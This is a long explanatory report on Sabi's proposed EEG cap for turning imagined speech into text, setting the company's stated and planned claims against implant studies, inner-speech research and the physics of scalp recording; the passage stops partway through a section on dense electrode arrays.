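# Sabi's EEG cap for turning imagined speech into text

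## What Sabi has announced and what it has shown

Sabi is a Californian startup developing a hat to turn silently imagined words into text. The wearer would think a sentence, without moving lips or throat, and it would appear on a connected phone or computer. Sensors in the hat would pick up the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull, and a large AI model would work out the words. When Sabi first announced itself in April 2026, it planned to sell a beanie first and a baseball cap later, but by October the baseball cap had become the first product. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that Sabi has put either on sale, and it has published no figure for how accurately its hardware reads words.

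Inner speech, also called imagined speech, is words said silently in the mind with no attempt to move the mouth or throat. In attempted speech, a person tries to talk aloud, whether or not any sound comes out. Sabi's wording leaves some doubt about which it means. Its website promises a device that "understands your thoughts and what you attempt to speak", according to The Blaze's *Anti-Trump Indian investor wants you to use this hat*. The press understood the product to read inner speech, and Sabi has since described it that way too. The distinction matters because a result with attempted speech does not necessarily carry over to words that a person only thinks.

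### The technology in outline

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns measured brain activity into commands or text for a computer. Sensors record a signal, electronics amplify and digitise it, and software maps the result to an output. A system that can tell only two mental states apart is a BCI if the computer acts on the difference. For example, the user might imagine squeezing a hand to click and relax to avoid clicking. Producing free text is far harder because each word is a choice among many thousands. Calling a device a BCI therefore gives little idea of how much it can read.

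Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity with sensors on or near the scalp. One nerve cell's current is much too weak to register there, so an electrode picks up the summed voltage of a great many cells active together, after fluid, bone and skin have weakened and spread it. EEG follows changes within thousandths of a second but locates them in the brain only roughly. Sleep laboratories and epilepsy clinics have used it for decades, according to Boing Boing's *A Silicon Valley startup wants to sell you a brain-reading beanie*, and it has also reached consumer products. White (2026), in *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift*, described noise-cancelling headphones from Neurable with 12 EEG sensors that track the wearer's focus and fatigue. Focus and fatigue change slowly, so such a device can average its readings over a long stretch, whereas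 a hat that types 30 words a minute has to identify a new word every two seconds.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Skull and skin distort magnetic fields much less than they distort voltages. However, the fields are extremely faint, and measuring them usually takes a large scanner in a shielded room, so MEG is a laboratory method rather than a wearable one. Meta is pursuing it as a route to communication without surgery, and *From Brain Waves to Words*, which Meta published in June 2026, describes its Brain2Qwerty system. In November Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, reported that Meta's researchers had used magnetic scans to reconstruct memorised sentences as healthy volunteers typed them. The average character error rate was 29 percent, which means that correcting 100 letters of text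 took about 29 insertions, deletions or changes. Sabi proposes to produce text from wearers who, unlike these volunteers, are not moving.

An implant consists of electrodes that surgeons place in or on the brain, or in one of its blood vessels. According to Physics World, Synchron mounts electrodes on a stent (a tiny hollow cylinder also used to keep heart arteries open) and leaves it permanently in a blood vessel in the brain. Paralysed people in trials have used it to operate computers. Other designs sit directly on the brain's surface. The flexible chip in Stanford Medicine's *Silicon Chips on the Brain* has a volume of about 3 cubic millimetres and carries 65,536 electrodes, with 1,024 channels for recording at the same time. A device can therefore have far more sensors than signals it records at once, which is a reason to ask for both numbers when a manufacturer gives only one.

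Implants have produced most of the striking results with speech. According to Hindustan Times' *A new device lets severely paralysed patients communicate more effectively* (2026), a group led by a Dr Chang enabled two severely paralysed people to communicate through an avatar, using gestures as well as words. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has come closer to Sabi's goal. Myle's *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* reports that an implant in the company's VOICE trial turned imagined speech into audible words in the patient's voice from before the illness, although peer-reviewed data were still to come.

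A decoder is a trained model that maps a stretch of brain recording to a word, letter, command or description. To build one, researchers record people's brain activity while knowing what they are saying, typing or imagining, adjust the model until its outputs match the known answers, and then test it on recordings that were not used in training. Many speech decoders also use a language model. If the brain signal fits both "feed the cat" and "feed the cap", the language model assigns a higher probability to "feed the cat". Some of the system's accuracy therefore comes from knowledge of English rather than from the brain signal.

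*FETTUCCINE* (Pandarinath, 2026) indicates how good decoders have become when the signal is strong. Its system, tested on public data from a person with electrodes in the cortex who was attempting to speak, reached a word error rate as low as 4.39 percent, or about one wrong word in 23. It ran on an ordinary mobile device at up to 370 times the speed needed to keep up with the speaker. Further training kept its performance usable on later days, an example of calibration, which means adjusting a decoder to one wearer or one day's signals. Computing power on a phone is no longer an obvious obstacle for a device like Sabi's, but results from an implant cannot establish whether a cap can supply a signal good enough to decode.

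### April 2026: the beanie

Sabi's plans became public through an article by Emily Mullin in Wired. *Silicon Valley Startup Debuts Brain-Reading Wearable Beanie* (Jungco, 2026), which described that article on 16 April, contains most of the figures since repeated about the company. The beanie would hold between 70,000 and 100,000 sensors. Its first version would produce roughly 30 words a minute, and Sabi expected the speed to rise as wearers got used to it. Decoding would rely on a "brain foundation model", a large model trained on many hours of brain recordings and then adapted to particular people or tasks. According to New Atlas' *This mind-reading beanie could make keyboards obsolete*, the beanie was due by the end of 2026, with the baseball cap to follow, and neither had an announced price.

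The sensor count set the announcement apart from earlier EEG products. A typical wearable EEG device has between a dozen and a few hundred sensors, according to *Put your thinking cap on literally* (Reid, 2026). Sabi was proposing several hundred times as many as devices at the top of that range. Each sensor has a footprint of 1 millimetre, according to *Sabi*, an entry in the directory of the technology event Deep Tech Week. The entry also lists one presentation by the company at a past edition, but this is not evidence that a device decoded anything on stage.

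Rahul Chhabra, the chief executive, and Atmadeep Banerjee, the chief technology officer, founded Sabi. Chhabra has a background in mathematics and electrical engineering, according to Deep Tech Week's *Rahul Chhabra*. The company's most prominent backer is Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI. He made the commercial case for a wearable to Wired, saying that if a billion people are to use a BCI every day to use their computers, "it can't be invasive".

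Khosla's argument about the market is hard to fault. Even Wilkins, in the sceptical article *Startup Says It's Invented a Beanie That Reads Your Mind*, found the commercial appeal clear and doubted that implants would ever reach a mass public. But Khosla's argument is about what a product for a billion people would have to look like. It gives no reason to think that such a product can read inner speech, and demand would be just as large if the physics ruled it out.

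Much of the April coverage draws on Mullin's Wired article and Sabi's website. New Atlas credits "Sabi via Wired", and Boing Boing, Reid and Jungco also refer to Wired. The numbers repeated in half a dozen outlets therefore all come from Sabi. Some of the coverage also made the company's target sound more certain. Jungco wrote that Sabi was aiming for 30 words a minute and Reid that it was hoping for that speed, but New Atlas wrote that the text will appear at about that speed.

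Reid wrote in Wired that EEG research can currently decode only a few imagined words or small commands, and that Sabi hopes to build on that research. This is commonly misread as a description of Sabi's prototype. The company has not published any list of words that its cap can recognise, so the misreading credits it with a modest success it has not shown. It also understates what Sabi has promised. New Atlas reported that the technology is supposed to pick up continuous speech, whereas conventional EEG devices are limited to finite sets of commands.

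Wilkins wrote that the company had yet to share any evidence that the product performs as advertised, and ChannelNews' *‘Mind-Reading’ Hat Can To Turn Thoughts Into Text, Claims Startup* reported that the technology had undergone no independent testing or peer review. ChannelNews also cited Tom Oxley, the chief executive of Synchron, who said that brain signals weaken significantly outside the skull, which makes real-time accuracy difficult. Oxley sells implants, so he has an interest in doubting the cap, as Khosla has in promoting it. But nobody in the debate disputes that the signals weaken. The Jerusalem Post likewise described signals outside the head as weaker and blurrier than those an implant records. Sabi also accepts the problem and proposes to address it with a very large number of sensors.

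### October to December 2026: the baseball cap

On 9 October, Bipsiq's *Sabi Raises $50 Million in Seed Funding Led by Khosla Ventures* (2026) reported a seed round, usually one of the first investments a startup takes from outsiders. Accel, Initialized Capital, DST Global, Collaborative Fund, Ascend and Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer of OpenAI, also took part. The investors may well have seen private tests before investing, but no results from any such tests have come out, and the size of the round shows only that the backers find the bet attractive.

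The product had changed since the spring. Bipsiq calls the baseball cap the company's first product and does not mention the beanie. In April several outlets described the sensors as metal disks resting on the scalp, but the October account says they detect brain activity through hair without touching the skin. Sabi may have altered the design, or the earlier reports may have been describing ordinary EEG. Bipsiq's report also omits two figures that led the April coverage, the number of sensors and the speed of 30 words a minute. Sabi has not necessarily dropped them, but it has not confirmed either by measurement.

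The cap is meant to contain a custom EEG chip, which Sabi says was made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for much of the industry. According to Bipsiq, part of the new money will go towards completing this chip. Both statements can be true, because chip designers often revise a design after receiving a first batch from the factory, but together they suggest that the electronics were unfinished in October. The rest of the money will pay for recording more brain data, manufacturing early devices and hiring specialists in neuroscience, hardware and machine learning. Sabi was also preparing devices for people on an early-access waitlist.

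In October the company had three uses in mind, which differ greatly in difficulty: converting imagined speech into text, controlling AI assistants through "trained mental signals", and predicting what a wearer is about to do with a digital device. The second presumably means that a wearer practises a few distinct mental acts and the cap learns to recognise them. This is close to what EEG systems have long done, and it doesn't require access to inner speech.

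Sabi plans to demonstrate early versions of its proposed interactions at CES 2027, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. A successful demonstration could involve any of the three uses. If a wearer summoned an AI assistant on stage with a practised thought, that would show that the cap can record usable signals in a noisy hall. This would be a real achievement for an EEG cap, but it would not prove that the cap can turn imagined speech into text. Testing that original promise would require sentences that the audience chooses on the spot, a wearer who stays silent and still, and a count of the errors.

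The plan for CES also fits poorly with the April timetable, because a company that intends to show early versions in January is unlikely to have finished ones in shops in December. A few people on the waitlist might still receive devices before the end of the year, but Bipsiq gives no date for them.

In early December Sabi previewed BrainLLM, a model for describing a thought instead of transcribing it. The April plan was for word-by-word typing. A description can be right about the subject of a thought without using any of the wearer's words, so even an accurate one would not show whether the cap can type those words.

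### Demonstrated, stated and planned

The evidence for the items in the table below varies widely. "Demonstrated" means that people outside the company could watch or check the result, "stated" means that Sabi describes something as already true, and "planned" means that it is still in the future.

| Item | Standing in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined speech into text | Planned; still under development in October | Bipsiq |
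| About 30 words a minute | Planned, as a target for the first version | Jungco |
| Continuous speech instead of fixed commands | Stated | New Atlas |
| 70,000 to 100,000 sensors | Stated | ChannelNews |
| Sensing through hair without touching the scalp | Planned; the stated aim of the sensor design | Bipsiq |
| More than 100,000 hours of labelled recordings | Stated | Bipsiq |
| Custom chip | Stated, with completion still planned in October | Bipsiq |
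| Encryption of brain data | Stated | New Atlas |
| Beanie on sale by the end of 2026 | Planned in April; the baseball cap now comes first | New Atlas, Bipsiq |
| Devices for the early-access waitlist | Planned, without a date | Bipsiq |
| Demonstrations at CES 2027 | Planned | Bipsiq |
| BrainLLM | Stated, in a preview by the company | Sabi |

No row in the table is marked "demonstrated". As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a sale, a price, a scientific paper on the cap, an accuracy figure for it, or a public demonstration in which it turned imagined speech into text. Startups often keep results private before a launch, so this is weak evidence that the cap fails. But without published results, any judgement of Sabi's prospects has to rely on other people's experiments.

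### Sabi's case as six premises

Sabi has not set out its reasoning step by step, but its statements imply an argument with six premises, and published research bears on each one. All six must hold for the product Khosla has in mind, a hat that a billion people use every day in place of a keyboard.

1. **Inner speech leaves a signal in the brain that is specific to its words.** It would not be enough for the signal to reveal that a person is talking silently. It has to differ between one word and another.

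2. **Dense scalp sensors can capture that signal.** Chhabra told Wired that with such dense sensing "it pinpoints exactly what and where neural activity is happening". The premise fails if the skull has already blurred away the differences between words before any sensor can record them.

3. **A decoder can turn the signal into words.** A keyboard needs an open vocabulary, one without a short fixed list. If the decoder works only with a closed vocabulary, where it picks from such a list, the cap becomes a silent remote control.

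4. **Training on many people lets the decoder work for a new wearer.** JoJo Platt, a neurotechnology consultant, told Wired that these devices must be ready out of the box and must "conform to me rather than me conforming to it". A cap that needs weeks of calibration for each buyer might still serve patients or researchers, but hardly a mass market.

5. **The result is fast enough to use.** Sabi's target is about 30 words a minute, and the time that a wearer spends correcting mistakes counts against it.

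6. **Sabi can keep the data private.** The company says that it encrypts the recordings before they go to the cloud. This premise is independent of the others in one respect: a cap that reads inner speech perfectly could still fail it, and the better the cap reads, the more a failure would expose.

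## Inner speech and the signal it leaves in the brain

Sabi assumes that silently saying a word produces brain activity specific to that word. Testing this requires a strict definition of inner speech, because several things that resemble it are easier to decode.

### What counts as inner speech

*Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015), a review of the psychological research, defines inner speech as a person's experience of language when they are not speaking out loud. This is too loose for judging a BCI, because it might also cover a paralysed person who tries hard to talk and produces nothing. Adding the condition that the person makes no attempt to move separates inner speech from attempted speech. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, likewise does not count a study of attempted speech as inner speech merely because nobody recorded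 any movement. Silent mouthing also falls outside the definition, because the lips and tongue move.

Silent reading is harder to classify. Many readers say or hear the words inwardly, but the page supplies those words, and their printed shapes produce a response in the visual part of the brain. A decoder that recognises what someone is reading may depend on that response, in which case it would fail when the person looks away and thinks. Speaking in the mind also differs from hearing a voice in the mind, although researchers often call both inner speech. *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand* (Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues, 2016) compares the difference to that between talking into a tape recorder and hearing the recording played back. Much of mental life has no words. *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* lists physical sensations, pure emotions,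 mental images and "unsymbolized thinking", which is thought without words or pictures.

Most experiments tell volunteers which word to say silently and when, whereas people outside the laboratory choose their own. Hurlburt and colleagues tested whether these two kinds of inner speech look alike in the brain. Five volunteers lay in an MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood flow, and followed prompts such as "to say 'elephant'". They then spent several days learning to describe what was in their minds when a beeper sounded at random, and returned to the scanner for 36 beeps each. They were speaking inwardly at 29 percent of those beeps. When they said words on request, activity was lower in Heschl's gyrus, part of the brain's primary hearing area, and higher in a frontal region linked to speech production. When the inner speech was spontaneous, activity in Heschl's gyrus rose and the frontal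 region showed no significant change.

The study had only five participants, and some of the contrast may arise because the researchers analysed prompted words in 32-second blocks but spontaneous ones as single moments. Still, the contrast is a reason to doubt that a decoder trained on prompted words will work equally well on a wearer's own. Composing a message falls between the two, since the wearer speaks deliberately but nobody supplies the words. Experiments have rarely covered this kind of inner speech. Alderson-Day, Weis and colleagues (2015), in *The brain's conversation with itself*, noted that studies up to then had relied on simple repetition of words or sentences.

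### What a thought-to-text device ought to type

Hurlburt and colleagues report that some people almost never talk silently to themselves and others almost always do, and that many who believe they do it constantly turn out, when sampled, to do it rarely or never. *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia* (2015) gives the average as about 20 percent of sampled moments, so for a typical wearer the cap should produce no text for most of the day. A wearer who reports little inner speech can still use it as a keyboard, as long as they can form silent sentences on purpose. A few people may form them in an unusual way. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* (2024) describes a man with a language impairment who often saw words as if on a teleprompter instead of hearing or saying them. If he means those words as a message, the cap should type them, but its decoder would probably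 need training on how he produces them.

Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe a condensed form of inner speech in which one word stands for a longer thought. "Interview" might stand for an appointment, the worry about it and the need to prepare. A faithful transcript would read "interview". A language model could expand that into a fluent sentence about being nervous, but even a correct expansion would be a guess, because the wearer never said the sentence. A typing device should leave the fragment as it is and let the wearer spell the thought out, as people do when they dictate.

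Someone writing to a colleague might consider "furious" before settling on "annoyed". Both words are inner speech and presumably both leave a signal, but only "annoyed" belongs in the message. Similarly, if a song is stuck in the wearer's head, the cap should ignore the lyrics unless the wearer wants to quote them, whether the wearer is silently singing them or just hearing them. A cap that decoded inner speech perfectly would still include unwanted words in both cases, so it needs a signal of which words the wearer means to send as well as a signal of the words themselves.

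### What electrodes in the motor cortex recorded

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) provides the most extensive evidence for word-specific signals. The study included four people who could no longer speak intelligibly, three because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and one because of a stroke. Surgeons had placed grids of 1.5-millimetre-long electrodes in each person's motor cortex, the strip of brain that directs movement.

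The participants tried to say, imagined, heard and silently read seven one-syllable words. The researchers picked words of similar length with no sounds in common, so that a decoder could not succeed by timing them alone. Guessing would have been right 14.3 percent of the time. The researchers decoded inner speech more accurately than that in all four people, and in one of them a simple classifier identified 72.6 percent of the imagined words, compared with 97.9 percent of the attempted ones.

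Imagined words produced a weaker version of the pattern for attempted words. When each word's pattern is plotted as a point, the seven attempted words form a ring, and the seven imagined words form a smaller ring in the same order. In one participant, imagined words were about 52 percent as far apart as attempted words. The smaller ring is also shifted to one side of the larger one. Kunz and colleagues call the direction of this shift the "motor-intent" dimension because it separates attempted speech from imagined speech, whatever the word.

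Three of the participants then used inner speech to produce sentences in real time. Every 80 milliseconds the software estimated the probability of each of 39 speech sounds, and a language model assembled the most likely words. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14, 24 and 33 percent. Two participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, which is close to what a keyboard needs, with error rates between 26 and 54 percent. Each large-vocabulary session tested only 15 to 29 sentences, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers trained separate decoders for inner and attempted speech on the same sentences, attempted speech gave clearly better results in two participants and similar results in the third.

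### Words that nobody asked for

All those sentences came from a screen, so Kunz and colleagues also tested whether the implants picked up words that people used of their own accord. They set tasks that tend to prompt inner speech, without mentioning it to the participants. One participant memorised three arrows, waited, and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited, the researchers could decode each arrow's direction from activity in a speech area better than chance, as if she were repeating "up, right, up". The effect disappeared when she memorised a single arrow or a drawn line, which is easier to remember as a picture. It grew stronger when the researchers told her to memorise the arrows in words. A second participant showed a weaker effect.

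In another task, two people counted coloured shapes on a crowded grid. The decoder could output only the numbers from one to twenty and ignored their usual order, yet its output tended to rise as the count went on. Open-ended thought was much harder to decode. When the researchers asked the same two people to think of something verbal, such as a film quotation, the decoder produced an average of 22.3 words for one and 9.3 for the other. It still produced 5.8 and 4.6 when they were asked to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words during verbal thought, but most of its output was gibberish and didn't show what either person was thinking.

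Private words could therefore slip into the output, and Kunz and colleagues tried two ways of preventing this. First, they trained a decoder for attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence. On recorded data this largely stopped the leaks without much loss of accuracy, but Sabi can't use this method because its cap has to read inner speech. The second was a silent password, "chittychittybangbang", which one participant had to say inwardly before the decoder would show anything. The password worked in 79 of 80 trials. The text it unlocked was much less accurate, with a word error rate of about 43 percent on a 50-word vocabulary. A cap could use such a lock to keep a stray song off the screen, but the lock cannot distinguish "furious" from "annoyed" once it is open.

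### A second brain region

Wandelt, Bjånes and colleagues (2024), in *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, recorded from a region further back in the brain that helps to process the sounds of words. Their two participants were paralysed by spinal injuries but could still talk. Each silently said one of eight words, two of them invented ("nifzig" and "bindip"), and a decoder tried to identify it in real time. It was right 79 percent of the time for the first participant and 23 percent for the second; chance was 12.5 percent. The first participant's result required 24 seconds of training data per word. For him, the invented words were about as easy to tell apart as the real ones, which suggests that the region represents sounds as well as meanings. This would matter for typing names and other words new to the decoder.

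The gap between the two participants shows how much results can vary. The second had 64 electrodes in the region, compared with 96 for the first, and fewer of his neurons responded differently to different words. The surgeons had also chosen both sites for studying hand movements, so a better position might have helped. Two participants are too few to separate these explanations.

In the first participant, a decoder trained on inner speech also recognised words that he read or spoke aloud. In a separate test with four words, he imagined either a word's sound or its written form. Both strategies worked, with accuracy as high as 94 percent (chance was 25 percent). Someone who pictures words in writing may therefore still produce a usable signal.

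### Why the scalp remains an open question

Across the two studies, inner speech left a word-specific signal in all six participants, though it was faint in some. The premise therefore holds for electrodes in the brain, at least when people silently say words on instruction. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) treats this work as settling whether inner speech can be decoded at all, but considers it an open question whether anyone can do so without surgery.

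An implant can detect a clear difference between two words that is lost in the signal reaching the scalp. In both studies, words differed in the pattern of activity across small groups of neurons, with some firing more for "spoon" and others for "python". A scalp electrode registers only the sum of that activity. If one word excites half the neurons in a patch and another word excites the other half, the patterns are completely different but the sums may be almost equal. The useful patches are also small. In one of Kunz and colleagues' participants, electrodes in the nearby hand area recorded plenty of neural activity, but that activity did not distinguish the words.

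EEG can pick up some signs of inner speech. *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation in inner speech* (2023) reports a slow change in voltage before people silently produced a speech sound, much like the one before they said it aloud. A cap might use this change to detect that a word is coming, but the same kind of preparation precedes any word, so it may not show which one. Wearers might also be able to strengthen their signals. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) describes a study in which eight people repeated syllables inwardly in a soft or a loud voice. Brain scans showed more activity in speech motor areas when the inner voice felt louder, but more activity overall does not necessarily make words easier to distinguish.

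### Nobody can check the labels

A decoder trains on known answers, which a keyboard records when people type and a microphone records when they speak. For inner speech, researchers have only the instruction they gave and the volunteer's own report. Marquardt and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because researchers would need a mind-reading device to record what someone was silently saying at a given moment, and they would need those records to build the device.

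Researchers have two partial ways to establish when imagined speech occurs. They can let volunteers think freely and report afterwards, but someone who truthfully reports having thought "I like bananas" may have done so 400 or 1,500 milliseconds earlier, and the informative parts of the signal last only tens of milliseconds. Or they can tell volunteers which word to say and when. This fixes the timing better, but the recording then also contains the brain's response to the instruction. Showing the word, waiting for a varying interval and then giving a neutral signal to start reduces this overlap but doesn't remove it. Such sessions are also slow and dull, and researchers can't tell from the data when a volunteer's mind has wandered. *Thinking out loud* (Nieto and colleagues, 2022), which presents a widely available set of inner-speech EEG recordings, concedes that there is "no guarantee at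 all" that participants performed the right mental activity.

Bad labels can make a decoder seem better or worse than it is. If the decoder is recognising a word that the volunteer has just seen, its score is too high. If volunteers were bored or imagined the word late, the decoder may miss a real signal. Csaky (2023), in *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, collected many trials from a few people and mostly failed to decode their inner speech from outside the head. The signal may never have reached the sensors, or the labels may have been wrong too often for the decoder to learn from them. The same doubt applies to Sabi's labelled recordings wherever a label records what a volunteer was supposed to be thinking.

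Some of the damage can be repaired. Kunz and colleagues used a training method that needs only the order of the sounds in a sentence and infers their timing. Mantegna, Poeppel and Orpella (2026), in *Mu rhythm motor–auditory delay in imagined speech mirrors overt speech timing*, first measured how soon volunteers said a syllable aloud after seeing it, typically 412 milliseconds, and used this to estimate when the imagined version began. Marquardt and colleagues train their decoder on silent reading instead of inner speech, so that they know both the word and its timing. They vary the font, size and colour at random to stop the decoder from relying on a word's appearance. The overlap between reading and inner speech in Wandelt and colleagues' first participant gives some reason to expect this to work, but that evidence comes from one person's implant, and a decoder trained on reading has not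 yet been shown to work on inner speech recorded at the scalp.

### Signals from muscles

Muscles also produce electricity, and those of the face, jaw and scalp lie outside the skull, as a cap's sensors do. If a volunteer slightly tightens the lips for one word and the cheeks for another, a decoder could tell the words apart from muscle activity alone, without any inner speech. The volunteer need not do this on purpose. Mantegna and colleagues found tiny, involuntary activity in the jaw and lips while people imagined syllables. In the one person for whom they compared this activity directly with that of real speech, it was about a tenth as strong.

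To check whether an EEG decoder is picking up muscle activity, researchers usually record the muscles separately and test how well a decoder works on those signals alone. Bhadra, Giraud and Marchesotti (2025), in *Learning to operate an imagined speech Brain-Computer Interface*, trained 15 people for five days to control an EEG system by imagining saying "fo" or "gi". They put sensors on a lip muscle and a cheek muscle, because saying "fo" rounds the lips and saying "gi" spreads them. They then trained a decoder on the muscle signals alone, compared its accuracy with that of the EEG decoder, and tested whether the two improved together or relied on the same frequencies. The frequency test mattered because the EEG decoder gave increasing weight to fast activity, up to 70 cycles a second, a range in which muscles are also active.

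It is uncertain how much facial muscle activity reveals about inner speech. In *Can we decode phonetic features in inner speech using surface electromyography?*, Nalborczyk, Grandchamp and colleagues (2020) cite an experiment that recognised the content of inner speech from muscle signals with a median accuracy of 92 percent, but add that other teams failed to do so. In their own experiment, they asked 25 students to say invented words such as "mumu" and "gigi" aloud and then in their heads. They recorded two speech muscles, along with forehead and forearm muscles to detect general tension. They could distinguish the two kinds of word well from the speech muscle signals when the students spoke aloud, but not, for the group as a whole, when the students only imagined speaking. Two students' imagined words did seem distinguishable, but this came from an unplanned follow-up analysis.

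The implant studies can largely rule out muscle activity as the source of the decoded signal. Kunz and colleagues could decode inner speech from a participant who could move only his eyes. Wandelt and colleagues found that a touch-sensing area of the brain became active whenever their participants talked aloud, but not during inner speech.

A cap on a healthy wearer could pick up signals from muscles as well as from the brain. Many buyers might not mind if it worked partly by reading muscles, as some devices do on purpose. But that would not show that inner speech can be read through the skull, and the cap could fail for a person whose face is paralysed. Muscle activity may reveal the words in some people and not in others, so a demonstration with a single wearer would need sensors on the face as well as in the cap.

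## What 100,000 scalp sensors could add

Implants have detected word-specific signals from inside the cortex. Sabi's second premise is that a cap with sensors packed densely enough can detect them from outside the skull. Whether it can depends on how much of the signal reaches the scalp and how many sensors are needed to record it.

### From cortical currents to a scalp voltage

When one nerve cell excites another, charged particles flow into the receiving cell near the point of contact, and an equal current leaves it elsewhere along its length. For a few thousandths of a second, the cell acts as a dipole, negative at one end and positive at the other. Most of the EEG signal comes from pyramidal cells, whose long branches stand side by side at right angles to the surface of the cortex. Because neighbouring dipoles point the same way, their voltages add up.

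The cells also have to be active at the same time. If 10,000 parallel cells act in step, their combined voltage is 10,000 times that of one cell. If their timing is random, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically about 100 times that of one cell (the square root of 10,000). EEG therefore best detects large, synchronised groups. *Physiologically Guided Modeling for EEG Multichannel Signals* accordingly treats the cells that respond together to a visual stimulus as a single effective dipole with a fairly stable direction.

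The current spreads through everything between the cortex and the skin. Iivanainen, Mäkinen and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial sampling of MEG and EEG revisited*, simulated this in a realistic computer model of the head. In their model, the fluid around the brain conducts electricity about five times as well as brain tissue, and the skull about one-fiftieth as well. Much of the current therefore flows sideways through the fluid, and the little that crosses the skull spreads out further on the way. The voltage at the skin is usually tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt), or about a fifty-thousandth of the voltage of an AA battery.

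Iivanainen and colleagues measured the blurring by describing each pattern of voltage on the scalp as a sum of ripples, from broad to fine, and counting how many ripples captured 99 percent of the pattern's energy. In a head made of one uniform material, the most detailed patterns needed about 350. Adding the skull removed fine ripples and reduced the count to 120, and adding the fluid removed more of them, leaving about 90.

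### How close together sensors need to be

Spatial sampling means measuring a continuous pattern at separate points. To record a ripple in that pattern, a cap needs at least two sensors per wavelength, so a ripple that repeats every 5 centimetres needs sensors no more than 2.5 centimetres apart. The spacing needed for the finest ripple of appreciable strength is called the spatial Nyquist spacing. Once sensors are that close, adding more between them mostly duplicates what their neighbours record.

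Iivanainen and colleagues estimate that EEG sensors should be 2.6 centimetres apart to capture 99 percent of the energy from every source in the cortex. Other estimates they review range from 5–8 millimetres to 50–59 millimetres, because researchers disagree about how much spatial detail is worth capturing. The widest spacing is based on the distance at which a source's voltage falls to a tenth of its peak. The narrowest helps only if the finest detail carries useful information and rises above the noise.

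Fine ripples are faint at the scalp because their voltage fades faster with distance than that of broad ones. In a uniform conductor, the share of a ripple's voltage that remains at a distance *d* is roughly e^(−2π*d*/λ), where λ is the distance between crests. The table assumes that the cortex lies 15 millimetres below the sensors. It leaves out the skull, so the real losses are probably greater.

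| Distance between crests | Sensor spacing needed | Share of the voltage that reaches the scalp |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 25 mm | 15 percent |
| 28 mm | 14 mm | 3.5 percent |
| 10 mm | 5 mm | 0.008 percent |
| 1.4 mm | 0.7 mm | less than 1 part in 10^29 |

The last row is for 100,000 sensors spread evenly over the top half of a head. No amplifier could detect brain activity that weak. If sensors this close together improve the decoding of words, the reason must be something other than finer detail from the brain.

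### The argument for a denser cap

Sabi argues that sensors packed much more densely than in a conventional cap would locate brain activity better, and the case for this is stronger than the table suggests. Because heads differ, a sparse cap may have no sensor over the spot where a wearer's signal is strongest. A dense cap would have one close to every spot, without a technician to position it. If thick hair lifted some sensors away from the head, others nearby could take over. Averaging over many sensors would also reduce the random noise that each one adds. And a decoder only has to tell one word's pattern from another's, not reconstruct the whole pattern on the scalp. The difference between two words may lie in a faint part of the pattern that a sparse cap misses.

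Pulkit Grover and Praveen Venkatesh of Carnegie Mellon University developed the theory behind that last point. According to *Systematically questioning the self-fulfilling prophecy of EEG's low resolution* (2017), which summarises the theory, earlier researchers underestimated the number of sensors needed because they calculated it from the spatial Nyquist rate. Robinson, Venkatesh and colleagues explain why in *Very high density EEG elucidates spatiotemporal aspects of early visual processing* (2017). The usual sensor spacing of 20–30 millimetres captures about 95 percent of the signal's energy, but energy is proportional to the square of voltage, so the missing 5 percent can amount to 22 percent of the voltage. Two words might produce the same broad pattern and differ mainly in the part of the signal that this spacing misses.

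Grover and Venkatesh's argument is a good reply to anyone who treats 128 electrodes as a fixed limit, but it works only for ripples that reach the scalp at a measurable strength. It applies well to the second row of the table, where 3.5 percent survives and good equipment might recover the signal, but not to the last row, where the signal is too weak to measure.

By contrast, Rao (2025), in *Information Capacity of EEG*, found in a simulation that the gains from adding electrodes levelled off at around 64 to 128. He simulated 64 sources on a circle, blurred their activity, added noise and calculated how much information between 8 and 128 electrodes could recover. Improving the ratio of signal power to noise power tenfold helped more, doubling or tripling the information. Rao concludes that the physics of measurement, rather than the decoding software, explains why EEG reveals broad mental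 states but not detailed ones.

The simulation is too simple to support that conclusion for a cap like Sabi's. Only eight underlying processes drove all 64 sources, so there was little extra detail for more electrodes to record, and Rao tested no array larger than 128. His ceiling on the capacity of EEG, tens of bits per sample, is also high enough that a single sample could in principle hold a word, since picking one from a list of 125,000 takes about 17 bits. But most of the bits in a sample concern other brain activity.

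No number of sensors can remove all uncertainty about where activity is happening, because different arrangements of current inside the head can produce the same voltages everywhere on the scalp. For example, if two patches of cortex face each other across a fold and become active together, their dipoles point in opposite directions and largely cancel. Chhabra therefore overstates what scalp measurements can do in saying that dense sensing "pinpoints exactly" where activity is happening.

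### What dense arrays have gained

Robinson and colleagues tested the idea on vision, where the brain's response is well understood. They placed 128 electrodes about 14 millimetres apart over the back of the head and showed volunteers flickering checkerboards with coarse, medium or fine squares, on the left or the right. They then used a decoder to try to identify which of the six checkerboards a person had seen, first with all 128 electrodes and then with four subsets whose electrodes were about 28 millimetres apart, the typical spacing in commercial caps. The data came from 16 people.

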